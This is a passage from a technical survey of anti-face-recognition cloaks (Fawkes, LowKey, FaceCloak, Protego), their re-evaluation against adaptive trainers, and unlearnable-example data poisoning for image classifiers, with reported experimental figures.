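As a remedy, Shan and colleagues proposed a Sybil identity, a second account that the user secretly controls. The user fills it with photos of someone else, such as a consenting friend or a computer-generated face. Fawkes then perturbs these photos so that their features match the user's real features. The account has a different name, so the trainer's system learns to associate features like these with someone other than the user.

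In the example, Alice runs a second account under the name "Carol" and posts a photo whose features are at (0.5, 0). The next street photo of Alice, at (0, 0), is 1 unit from the leaked photo and half a unit from Carol's, so the system identifies her as Carol. Another photo of Alice, taken in different light, might have features at (1.2, 0), which is closer to the leaked photo than to Carol's, so the system would recognise her. Posting more Sybil photos makes recognition less likely but doesn't rule it out.

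With one Sybil photo for each photo the user had cloaked, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photos in the training set were uncloaked. Using two Sybil photos per cloaked photo raised protection by another 5.5%. In these tests, the user knew which extractor the trainer had. When the user had to prepare for four possible extractors, average protection with the same share of uncloaked photos was lower, though still above 65%.

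The remedy is demanding for an ordinary user, who has to maintain a convincing second account and keep the trainer from linking it to the first. Shan and colleagues assumed that trainers wouldn't try to link accounts for millions of people. They also suggested the simpler precautions of removing name tags from friends' photos and using privacy laws to have photos taken down.

### LowKey: pushing away from the original face

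In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) argued that Fawkes was designed for the wrong kind of system. Large face recognition systems generally don't train a classifier on each person's photos. They keep the extractor fixed and, like Clearview's software, look for matches among stored vectors. The stored, named photos form the gallery, and a new photo of an unknown person is a probe. A cloak then only has to keep a person's gallery vectors far from the vectors of that person's future probes.

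LowKey changes a photo $x$ into $x'$ by solving

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[D_i(x,\,x')+D_i(x,\,G(x'))\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x')$$

$D_i$ is based on the squared distance between two photos in the feature space of surrogate $i$, and $G$ blurs the photo slightly. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing their features in a network trained on ordinary photographs. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much protection the tool gives up to keep the photo looking like the original.

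Fawkes moves Alice towards a point chosen from a dissimilar identity. LowKey's objective has no such target, so it moves her away from (0, 0) in whichever direction increases the distance fastest. LowKey also sets no fixed bound on the perturbation, so some photos change more than others.

LowKey accounts for the trainer's processing in more detail. Each distance calculation includes finding the face, cropping it, rotating it into a standard position and shrinking it to 112 by 112 pixels, as a real system would. The blurred term forces the perturbation to use broad, smooth changes that survive blurring. When Cherepanova and colleagues blurred the photos as a defence, their eight test networks recognised 13–23% of probes if LowKey had been run without this term and at most 1% if it had been run with it.

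LowKey also uses more surrogates than Fawkes, which relied on one extractor made robust by adversarial training. LowKey's four networks pair each of two 152-layer architectures with each of two face-recognition training methods, ArcFace and CosFace. Cherepanova and colleagues trained them on over five million photos of 85,000 people.

### LowKey's results, and a disagreement about Fawkes

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on far more photos than the 82-photo test. They used FaceScrub's photos of 530 people, and for the Amazon test they added a million photos of other people. They protected every gallery photo of 100 randomly chosen people, then submitted unaltered probes of the same people. At rank 1, the system succeeds if the first photo it lists shows the right person. At rank 50, it succeeds if any of the 50 nearest photos shows that person, which is closer to how police compile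 a list of suspects.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, rank 50 | Microsoft, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

These are recognition rates, so lower numbers are better for the user. Fawkes made almost no difference at rank 50. At rank 1, it protected fewer than a quarter of probes on Amazon, compared with the 100% reported in Fawkes's own test there.

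Neither paper explains the disagreement. The tests obviously differ in the number of people, and they may also differ in how they count protection. Suppose a service reports a match only above a similarity of 0.8, and a new photo of Alice has a similarity of 0.6 to her cloaked photos and 0.5 to everyone else's. The service reports no match, so a test like the one in *Fawkes* counts this as protection. But Alice would still be first in a ranked list. Ranking is the better test of protection against a company that shows its customers a list of candidates.

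LowKey did much worse on full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon recognised 32.5% of probes at rank 50 at LowKey's strongest setting and 94.5% at its weakest. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the service's cropping and shrinking, which alter large photos more, and they advise users to apply LowKey to smaller images. Cutting the gallery from about 17 photos per person to five lowered the rate from 32.5% to 11%. Each extra photo is another chance of a match, so users who post less are better protected, contrary to the advice to flood the internet with cloaked photos.

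Saving the protected photos as JPEG files had little effect, raising Amazon's rank-50 rate from 2.4% to 3.8%. The visible changes to faces were a bigger problem, and Cherepanova and colleagues call them noticeable for both tools. LowKey alters skin texture and adds spots to the face. Fawkes sometimes drew what looked like a moustache or lines on the nose, though according to UChicago CS, its developers had updated the software by August 2020 to prevent the worst distortions. Increasing LowKey's penalty for visible change from 0.05 to 0.08 raised Amazon's rank-50 rate to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that it may be impossible to fool the best systems without visible changes.

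### Is it poisoning if nothing is trained?

Shan and colleagues describe Fawkes as data poisoning, but their test on Amazon's service doesn't quite fit that description. They noted that the service doesn't train a network on the uploaded photos and only compares similarity scores, and that they hadn't designed cloaks for such a system. Cherepanova and colleagues call LowKey an "evasion tool" and use "data poisoning" only for Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues treat both tools as poisoning.

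LowKey alters a photo the way an evasion attack does, by perturbing it until a trained network gives the wrong output for it. But unlike in an evasion attack, the altered photo sits in the gallery and the system fails on a later, unaltered photo. A nearest-neighbour system trains only by storing labelled examples, so for the user's purposes the gallery is its training data. It therefore seems fair to call this poisoning, although the extractor's weights stay the same.

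If the extractor is fixed, each cloaked photo works or fails separately, and one leaked photo can be enough to identify Alice even if the rest are cloaked. A trained classifier has to fit all of her photos at once, so a few leaked ones may or may not change its prediction. In the LowKey test, Fawkes did little better against Microsoft's service, which apparently trains on uploaded photos, than against Amazon's.

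Surveys have avoided the question. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) organises such tools by the stages of a face recognition system. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes Fawkes and LowKey as "privacy filters", which act against recognition, and separates them from unlearnable examples, which act against training.

### The tools in 2026

Fawkes can still be downloaded free for Windows, macOS and Linux, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). It had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and over 840,000 by May 2022, when its developers last updated both the program and the count. Download counts are a poor measure of use, and nobody seems to know how many people cloak their photos regularly. Fawkes has no phone version, so users have to move each picture to a computer to cloak it before posting.

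In early 2021, the Fawkes developers reported signs that Microsoft had trained its Azure service against Fawkes, and they released a fix. The later version 1.0 replaced the extractor with ArcFace models and chose among models at random when computing a cloak, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). Using ArcFace made Fawkes more similar to LowKey, but the 2021 LowKey comparison doesn't cover this version. Neither update helped photos that people had already cloaked with older versions and posted.

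Maintenance of Fawkes has since lapsed. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the last change to the code as August 2023, and it listed 42 open issues in March 2025. Its page *GitHub / Shawn-Shan/fawkes issues and pull requests* includes complaints from 2024 that the program wouldn't install on Windows or run on Linux. Cloaking takes about a minute per photo on a computer without a graphics processor.

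LowKey is a website rather than a program, so users don't have to install anything, but they have to send their unprotected photos to somebody else's server. In November 2024, the site still offered to process photos in about 30 seconds each and promised to delete them afterwards.

BGR considers it unclear whether Fawkes works against current AI systems, and suggests uploading a cloaked photo and its original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because the chatbot can match the clothes and background without comparing the faces, and because it doesn't test the extractor that a dedicated face search company uses.

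### What newer face-protection methods claim

Many newer methods try to make protection quicker or better looking. Some generate make-up on the face instead of noise, and others compute one mask that a person can add to all their photos. Earlier single-mask methods, such as OPOM and AdvCloak, needed many photos of each user. FaceCloak, presented in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), needs only one. It generates a small set of synthetic photos of the user (eight can be enough) with different poses and lighting. It then computes a single mask that moves all of them towards the most distant identity in a gallery and away from the nearest one. The mask may change some pixels more than others, for example around the eyes, nose and mouth.

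FaceCloak's protection rate at rank 1 averaged 85–88% over six face recognition networks, depending on the surrogate. The best earlier methods in the same comparison reached 77–82%. At rank 5, where the system gets five guesses, FaceCloak averaged 79–83%.

These figures can't replace those for Fawkes, because Yahn and colleagues define success differently. Their cloak succeeds if an operator compares the cloaked photo with a gallery of unaltered photos and fails to recognise the person. This would help someone who posts photos anonymously, but Fawkes is meant for people whose cloaked photos are in the gallery. A cloak can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose Alice's cloaked photos are at (10, 0) again, but Bob is now at (12, 0). If an operator looks up a cloaked photo in a gallery with Alice's real features at (0, 0), Bob is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 10, and the cloak succeeds.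 But if the gallery holds her cloaked photos and the operator looks up a new photo at (0, 0), Alice is nearer, at a distance of 10 against 12, and the cloak fails.

Many other recent papers report protection above 90%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined how protection had been measured for 13 methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that only the earliest was tested with the face aligned before recognition. Most of the other tests shrank the whole photo to the network's input size or cropped a rough box around the face. Real systems rotate and scale the face into a standard position, which resamples the pixels differently and can weaken a perturbation.

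Parlayıcı and colleagues put photos protected by a standard attack through a realistic process, and protection for the same files fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. With a stronger attack of their own, it fell only from 92.9% to 86%. On three newer recognition networks, however, the standard attack lost 90–98% of its protection and the stronger one lost 20–69%. A reported protection figure above 90% may therefore not hold in a real system, depending on the method and the network.

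The thresholds were also too lenient. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four similarity thresholds from 2021, which should accept about 1% of strangers as matches but accepted 2.3–5.4% when the input was whole photos. Lenient thresholds make it harder for a user to avoid being matched with their own photos, so this error understates protection, whereas the missing alignment usually overstates it.

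Much of the loss is avoidable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment when calculating the perturbation, protection rose by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial service and the three newer networks. LowKey had already done this in 2021, and had also tested its cloaks against a gallery of other photos of the same person. Later researchers mostly dropped both practices.

Other work tries to protect cloaks from trainers who would remove them. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a cloak that its owner can remove with a key. The method trains against a simulated opponent that tries to restore the original photo, to make the cloak harder for others to remove. The paper also describes Fawkes as having limited robustness to common image transformations, which conflicts with the blurring and augmentation tests in *Fawkes*.

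Studies still rarely test against such opponents. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested most protective perturbations, including those for faces, only against trainers who did not adapt or adapted weakly, and that there was little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

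## The re-evaluation of Fawkes and LowKey: what happens when the trainer moves second

In an early study, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaks against a trainer who adapts. They concluded that Fawkes, LowKey and any later tools of the same kind cannot protect people from face recognition for long. They posted the study in 2021 and presented it in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

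"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that a cloak has to defeat every system anyone trains on the photo for as long as the person still resembles it, which may be ten years or more. The user can't change the cloak once a trainer has copied the photo, but the trainer can wait and use whatever methods exist later. The photo stays useful in the meantime because faces change slowly, so a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

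Research on evasion attacks gives little reason to expect such a cloak. It shows that for almost any given network, an attacker can find a perturbation that fools it, but a cloak has to be a single perturbation that fools all networks, including ones that nobody has built yet. People who wear printed glasses to fool a camera can also design them after the system is in use, and change the design if it stops working. People who cloak their photos have to choose the perturbation before the network is trained, and they usually never find out whether it worked, because they can't test the trainer's system.

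### The one-round game and the many-round game

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the usual test of a cloak as a game with one round. The user perturbs a set of correctly labelled photos $\mathbf{X}$ to get $\mathbf{X}_{\text{adv}}$. The trainer receives the perturbed photos with their labels and trains a classifier $f$ on them. The classifier then labels a new, unaltered photo $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The user wins if

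$$f(x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad O(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{X}_{\text{adv}})=1$$

where $O$ is a judge of appearance that returns 1 if the perturbed photos still look like the originals.

In the many-round game, the user posts new photos in each round $i$ and perturbs them with the best method available, $\text{Attack}_i$. The trainer keeps all the photos from earlier rounds and can train on any of them with any method, $\text{train}_i$. Both sides can change methods between rounds, but the user can apply a new method only to new photos, while the trainer can also apply one to old photos.

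Suppose Alice posts cloaked photos every year from 2021, always with the latest tool. In 2024 the trainer finds a method that resists the cloaks of 2021 and 2022 but not those of 2023 and 2024. The trainer discards the later photos, trains on the earlier ones, and recognises Alice. A better cloak in 2025 doesn't help her, because the trainer can ignore her new photos too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common description of cloaking as an arms race, since a single success by the trainer is enough to undo Alice's protection.

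The trainer wins the game only if a method that resists an old cloak appears before the user's face has changed too much, so the game doesn't prove that cloaks will fail. The outcome depends on how face recognition develops and how much effort trainers make. The experiments tested both of the trainer's options, which Carlini later summed up in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS* as "just wait" and "train a better model".

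### The set-up

The main experiments used FaceScrub, a dataset of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each celebrity, 70% of the photos represented those posted online, and the other 30% served as new, unaltered test photos. Each experiment treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's posted photos at the tool's strongest setting, leaving the other 529 celebrities' photos uncloaked. The results are averages over 20 celebrities who each served as the user.

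Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the original Fawkes (version 0.3, July 2020), its successor (version 1.0, April 2021) and LowKey (January 2021). The trainer used a fixed feature extractor and gave each test photo the name on the stored photo with the closest features.

The re-evaluation started with WebFace, the extractor for which the original Fawkes computes its cloaks. The system misidentified 55–77% of the cloaked users' test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The cloaks worked in a one-round game, but gave less protection than the 95–100% reported in *Fawkes*. Part of the gap probably comes from how the system matches faces. When the trainer instead trained a new last layer, as in the main *Fawkes* tests, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors on at least 93% of test photos.

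### A trainer who uses the tool

Anyone can run Fawkes and LowKey, including companies that want to defeat them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked the photos of 265 of the celebrities with the old Fawkes, 150 of them also with LowKey and only 50 with Fawkes 1.0. They then trained WebFace to assign the original and cloaked versions of each photo to the same person, for 500 steps of 32 photos each, and kept the resulting extractor. A trainer can do this without knowing how the tools compute a cloak.

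With this extractor, the system made no more errors on cloaked users than on the average person, even though none of the cloaked users had been among the 265. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, gives the error rate as 5–8% for both cloaked and uncloaked users. The extractor also resisted all three tools on PubFig, a collection of photos of 150 celebrities that was not used to train it. The averages are imprecise because they cover only 20 users, but the fall in the error rate from as much as 77% to below 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

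Shan and colleagues had found that general adversarial training could weaken Fawkes's protection, but training on the tools' own output removed it. The trainer's task is easier in this case because a cloak on a scraped photo is already fixed, whereas general adversarial training has to prepare a network for perturbations that somebody will design against it once it is finished. A trainer might also remove the protection by accident, because many people have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online under the same name, and an extractor trained on such photos learns to treat them alike.

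A more resistant extractor may recognise ordinary photos less well. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by using two extractors. Their system first runs MagFace, a highly accurate model, and uses the resistant one only if MagFace finds no close match. They set the threshold for a close match so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed the second extractor. This kept MagFace's 96.6% accuracy on ordinary photos and most of the resistance to cloaks.

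Users could respond by cooperating. If Bob cloaks his photos to have the features of Alice's real face, a new photo of Alice will closely match Bob's cloaked photos, and the system won't use the second extractor. But the trainer can check whether the matching photo is cloaked and, if it is, use the second extractor.

### Detecting cloaks

Such a check is possible because cloaks are easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image network on cloaked and uncloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. For both Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked (precision), and it flagged 99.8% of the cloaked photos (recall). At Fawkes's lowest setting, which makes the faintest cloaks, recall was still 98.4%. A detector trained only on Fawkes also found 99.8% of the photos cloaked by LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey found just 44% of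 those cloaked by Fawkes.

Half of the photos in this test were cloaked, and the precision would be much lower on the open web, where cloaked photos are rarer. Judging by the test's figures, the detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of ordinary photos. If only 1,000 photos in a million are cloaked, it finds 998 of them but also flags about 2,000 ordinary ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false. These false alarms hardly matter to a trainer who discards the flagged photos. They matter more if the police take an interest in people for using cloaks, a possibility that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise, because most of the people flagged would never have cloaked a photo.

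### A trainer who only waits

A trainer who doesn't know or care about cloaks could still defeat them by replacing an old extractor with a better one, as companies do anyway to improve accuracy. To test this, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried the same cloaked photos on extractors that nobody had trained to resist cloaks. The table lists the extractors roughly by age, and "works" means that the cloak substantially raised the error rate.

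| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | works | works | works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | works | works |
| Celeb1M | fails | works (100% error) | works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | fails | fails | works |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | fails | fails | mostly fails (16% error) |

The original Fawkes worked only on the extractor it was computed for, so its failures are better evidence of poor transfer than of the passage of time. Fawkes 1.0 worked on most of the older extractors but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, so people who downloaded the new version were unprotected against a model that was already public.

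The evidence that waiting defeats LowKey is weaker, since it rests entirely on the image-text model CLIP, which OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP, so they made one by fine-tuning CLIP on two face collections. This brought its accuracy on FaceScrub above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. They then averaged the weights, giving 60% to the fine-tuned model and 40% to the original. This reduced accuracy to 92% and the error rate under LowKey to 16%, about twice the model's ordinary error rate.

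A trainer who was only waiting for better accuracy would presumably have stopped at the first version, on which LowKey still worked fairly well. The averaged version is a natural choice only for someone who also wants resistance to altered images. So the CLIP result shows that an extractor that largely resists LowKey already existed in 2021, but not that a trainer who didn't care about altered images would have used it.

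In another experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied the effect of time over a longer period, using ordinary photographs instead of faces. They computed perturbations against four networks from 2015 or earlier, with a bound of 16/255, and tested the same perturbed images on 14 later networks. The original four never included the correct label in their top five predictions. A network from December 2015 included it 36% of the time and one from October 2020 86% of the time, compared with 97% on unaltered images.

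Over five years the perturbations lost most of their effect, but the decline was uneven, and a network from 2018 did better than most of the later ones. The perturbations still affected even the 2020 network, whose first guess was right on only 57% of the perturbed images, compared with 83% of the originals.

### Old cloaks and uncloaked photos

When a user had cloaked all their photos with Fawkes 1.0, Celeb1M failed on every test photo. When the user had cloaked half with 1.0 and half with the older version, the error rate was 6%, which is no protection. The older cloak has little effect on Celeb1M, so this problem affects anyone who posted photos cloaked with it.

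Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that protection also fell sharply when a user cloaked every photo but one. FaceScrub celebrities had about 66 posted photos each on average, so one photo is about 1.5% of the total. Shan and colleagues had found that cloaking tolerated more uncloaked photos, but they tested trained classifiers rather than nearest-photo matching.

A trainer can collect only photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out and compare new pictures with those. For most adults, this may matter more than any weakness of a particular tool. Someone with a clear, named photo online from 2019 would be recognisable for years, even if a perfect cloak had appeared in 2020. Sybil accounts and other cooperative schemes don't help against this trainer, who never collects their photos. Cloaking could still help mainly people who had no photos online before the tools came out, because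 they had kept their faces offline or were too young.

### Replies to the argument

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may have made recognition easier than it is in practice, because only one person at a time used a cloak and the photo collection was tidy and correctly labelled. If thousands of people in a database cloaked their photos, some of the cloaked photos might happen to lie near Alice's real features and be matched instead of hers. But widespread cloaking would also give trainers a stronger reason to collect examples and adapt.

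Other features of the test favoured the user. The system had only one guess, while a police officer might look through 50 candidates. The photos were also aligned and cropped to the face before the tools perturbed them, so the cloaks didn't have to survive those steps. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that, on three newer recognition networks, alignment can remove almost all the protection of a standard attack. Their main tests didn't include Fawkes or LowKey, and LowKey's design accounts for alignment, but a more realistic test would probably have made at least some cloaks look less effective.

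In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) accept that cloaks can fail but question whether a cloak must guarantee protection. They argue that people with few resources can't expect guarantees against governments and large companies, and that a cloak is still useful if it delays them. They also argue that defeating a cloak takes an analyst's attention, which is scarce in a system meant to process millions of faces automatically.

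This is probably true where an analyst has to examine each photo. But the adaptive training in the experiments worked for all users at once and needed only a public collection of faces and a short training run, so the effort per person falls as the database grows. The argument is stronger for companies that don't adapt, where the time gained depends on when they next replace their extractor.

Someone who would have posted a photo anyway loses little by using a temporary cloak, but someone who posts only because of the cloak ends up with a photo in the database that a later system may recognise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn of this false sense of security, but they didn't study users, so it isn't clear how many people post only because of a cloak. Lagogiannis and colleagues consider the criticism valid and defend such tools only if users are adequately warned of the risks.

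One technical defense is to make each user's cloak different in a way the trainer can't reproduce. The adaptive trainer succeeded because a model that learned to resist 265 people's cloaks also resisted everyone else's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might prevent this, but they call designing such a tool an open problem and add that it would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits.

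As a possible starting point, Lagogiannis and colleagues trained 80 filters that protect a face while imitating popular Instagram effects, so a user could choose a different one for each photo. The recognition system matched two photos of the same person more easily when they had the same filter, and mixing filters preserved more of the protection. They compare mixing filters to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once, and say that the security of their method still needs testing. The comparison overstates that security, because a one-time pad relies on a secret key, while anyone can download the filters and train on all of them.

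### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If the argument is right, the old tools should work poorly now, and new cloaks should work until trainers adapt to them. Recent tests mostly fit this pattern, although none of the three tests described here repeats the experiment with an adaptive trainer.

Lagogiannis and colleagues retested Fawkes and LowKey by checking whether a recognition network still matched a cloaked photo with its own original. ArcFace matched 86% of photos cloaked at Fawkes's highest setting and 97% of those cloaked with LowKey. FaceNet matched 52% and 47%. This is the hardest case for a cloak, because the pose, lighting and expression are identical. The networks are also old, and both Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey could fool them in the 2021 study. The results therefore reflect the difficulty of the test more than a decline in the cloaks' effectiveness over time.

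Parlayıcı and colleagues provide better evidence on newer networks, and some of it goes against the prediction. Their strongest attack, which concentrates the perturbation where it has most effect and accounts for alignment, protected 83.9% of photos on the three newer networks, even though they had computed the perturbations only on models from 2016 to 2019. Strong enough cloaks can evidently transfer to later networks. But the three networks already existed when the researchers designed the attack, and nobody had trained them to resist it.

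The third test used a mask computed separately for each person. In *Protego*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a search database of about 41,000 FaceScrub photos. For each search, they measured the share of a person's $K$ photos that appeared among the first $K$ results. The average was 71.68% without protection and at most 1.05% when either the stored photos or the search photo carried the mask.

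Wang and colleagues had computed the masks on nine networks other than the one in that test, but several of the nine shared its architecture or training data. The low recall is good evidence that a current cloak can defeat a current system, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues never denied. They expected that someone could also design a cloak to defeat CLIP, and that it would fail when newer models appeared.

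Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier masks that a trainer can exploit without any training. The older methods give all of a person's protected photos similar features, so somebody who downloads a cloaked profile picture and searches with it could find the person's other cloaked photos. *Protego*'s masks are designed to keep the features of protected photos apart, and they reduced recall in this case from 71.68% to 18.09%. That is still much higher than when only the query photo or only the photos being searched were protected.

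None of these studies tested the prediction directly, which would mean running photos that people cloaked in 2020 or 2021 through the recognition systems of 2026. The best evidence on how cloaks age is still the failure of Fawkes 1.0 against MagFace and the gradual decline in the experiment with ordinary photographs.

Artists who use Glaze and Nightshade to protect their images from generative models must also publish an altered picture before the trainer decides how to process it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed both face cloaks and safeguards against generative models, and concluded that claims of protection most often fail when the opponent knows about the method and adapts to it.

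### Law instead of cloaks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws restricting face recognition, because no technical tool can protect photos already in a database. A law can apply to those photos. Wang and colleagues note that some governments have demanded that companies remove their citizens' data. A company can delete both the photos and the models trained on them, as Clarifai did with the photos from OkCupid.

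However, a law may not reach every trainer. According to Wang and colleagues, the lack of agreement between countries still hinders enforcement. A company can scrape photos of people in one country from an office in another, and regulators may never notice a stalker who uses a downloaded extractor. Zhang and colleagues add that litigation and regulation come after the misuse, while the owner of a photo can act before publishing it.

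A commentary in ICLR Blogposts makes a similar objection. It recommends a technical stopgap while better laws are prepared, because legislation is slow and countries approach AI differently. It also notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical solution was possible. But unlike most stopgaps, a cloak fails retroactively. If a trainer finds a way around it before the law arrives, every photo that people posted under its protection becomes searchable at once.

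## Unlearnable examples: making published data useless for training

Unlearnable examples have a broader aim than cloaks, which are meant to hide one person. They are meant to make a classifier trained on the altered images do badly on all ordinary images of the protected classes. This is availability poisoning, but a publisher who uses it for protection has less reason than an attacker to hide it, because the publisher's goal is also met if a trainer notices the damage and discards the images.

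The publisher could be someone posting their own photos or, as *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests, a social media company. The company could alter every picture on its site before showing it, so that competitors who scrape the site gain nothing. The difference matters below because only the company can alter a whole dataset.

### Error-minimising noise

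The name comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*. (This is a different team from the one behind MetaPoison.) Their method sounds backwards, because it makes the training images easier to classify. The publisher solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner minimisation looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that gives image $i$ the lowest loss under its correct label $y_i$. The outer one trains a surrogate network's weights $\theta$ to lower the same loss. Adversarial training has the same form, except that its inner step raises the loss.

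In practice the publisher alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps and adjusting every image's noise to lower the loss, until the surrogate makes hardly any errors. Each round of training is short, presumably so that most of the drop in loss comes from the noise.

An image with a loss near zero also has a gradient near zero, so it barely changes the weights. If the noise on a photograph of a bird is enough for the network to classify it correctly, the network learns little from it about what birds look like. The trainer's own network starts from random weights, so its loss isn't low until it learns to use the noise, but this is quicker than learning to recognize the bird itself.

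The publisher can compute separate noise for each image, or compute one pattern for each class and add it to every image in that class. Huang and colleagues tested both methods with noise bounded by 8/255 and ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training images | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
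| Unaltered | 96.0% | 94.8% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Noise for each image | 8.2% | 19.9% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Noise for each class | 9.1% | 16.4% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% in the last two columns. The ImageNet test with separate noise for each image used only a fifth of the data. With more data, the network trained on unaltered images reached 76.5%. Noise computed on ResNet-18 also worked against three other architectures, though less well against VGG-11, which still reached 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with separate noise for each image.

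Noise shared by all images in a class is more effective but easier to expose, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A trainer might estimate the shared pattern and subtract it. The publisher also has to guess how the trainer will divide images into classes.

A publisher can protect a single class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images in CIFAR-10, the trained network misclassified birds but classified everything else about as well as before. They then altered the photos of 50 people in WebFace and left those of the other 10,525 unchanged. The trained network recognised the 50 people in 16% of new photos, compared with 86% for the rest. The publisher doesn't need the trainer's data, since the noise came from a separate collection of 100 people.

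But the same network could still tell fairly well whether two photos showed the same person from the protected 50. Photos of the thousands of unprotected people had been enough to train a good feature extractor, which is all that a system needs if it compares stored vectors, as Clearview's does. Comparison failed only when every photo in WebFace carried the noise. The chance that a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair then fell from 99.8% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

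### Adversarial poisons

Fowl and colleagues went in the opposite direction and raised the loss. They trained a network on clean data, fixed its weights at $\theta^*$, and attacked its own training images:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

This is an ordinary evasion attack, except that the altered images become training data with their correct labels. In a second version, the publisher assigns each class a wrong target class and pushes all of its images towards that target, for example every dog towards "cat".

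Fowl and colleagues' perturbations, bounded at 8/255, cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. In the same comparison, accuracy was 19.85% with error-minimising noise and 90.52% with random noise. On all of ImageNet, the second version of their attack cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the first cut it to 36.63%. They suspect that with 1,000 classes, the first version pushes most images towards a few of them, which makes the added features less useful for telling classes apart.

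Huang and colleagues had already tried noise that raises the loss and found that networks still learned from the images when each image had its own perturbation. They used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss most and clips the total change to the bound. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) attribute the different outcome to the number of steps.

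A likely reason is that a poison has to do more than an evasion attack. A few steps can push a picture of a dog across the boundary into "cat", which is enough for an evasion attack. A poison also has to work on a newly trained network, so the cat features must be strong and consistent enough for that network to learn to rely on them rather than on the dog. Further steps keep raising the loss after the image has crossed the boundary, and probably strengthen those features. But the number of steps may not be the whole explanation, because Fowl and colleagues also cropped and flipped the images at random while computing the noise, which had made a large difference in *Witches' Brew*.

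Networks trained on these poisoned images do learn features, but attach them to the wrong labels, so "nothing to learn" can't explain why the poisons work. For example, a network trained on dogs with added cat features learns that cat features mean "dog", and then calls real cats dogs. The trained networks fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly, at 99.99% for ResNet-18, but classified only 6.16% of their clean versions correctly. When Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling each poisoned image with the class it had been pushed towards, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

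### Noise as a shortcut

Both methods give the network a feature, called a shortcut, that predicts the label more easily than the picture's content does. Many kinds of unlearnable noise are linearly separable or nearly so, which means a classifier with no hidden layers can sort the noise patterns by class.

To see how a classifier comes to rely on the shortcut, suppose it separates cats from dogs using two features. The first, $u$, describes the ears and is +1 for 80% of cats and −1 for 80% of dogs. The second, $v$, measures a faint pattern in the pixels and is +1 or −1 at random in ordinary photos. The classifier computes $au+bv$ and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Training on ordinary photos therefore raises $a$, leaves $b$ near zero, and reaches 80% accuracy.

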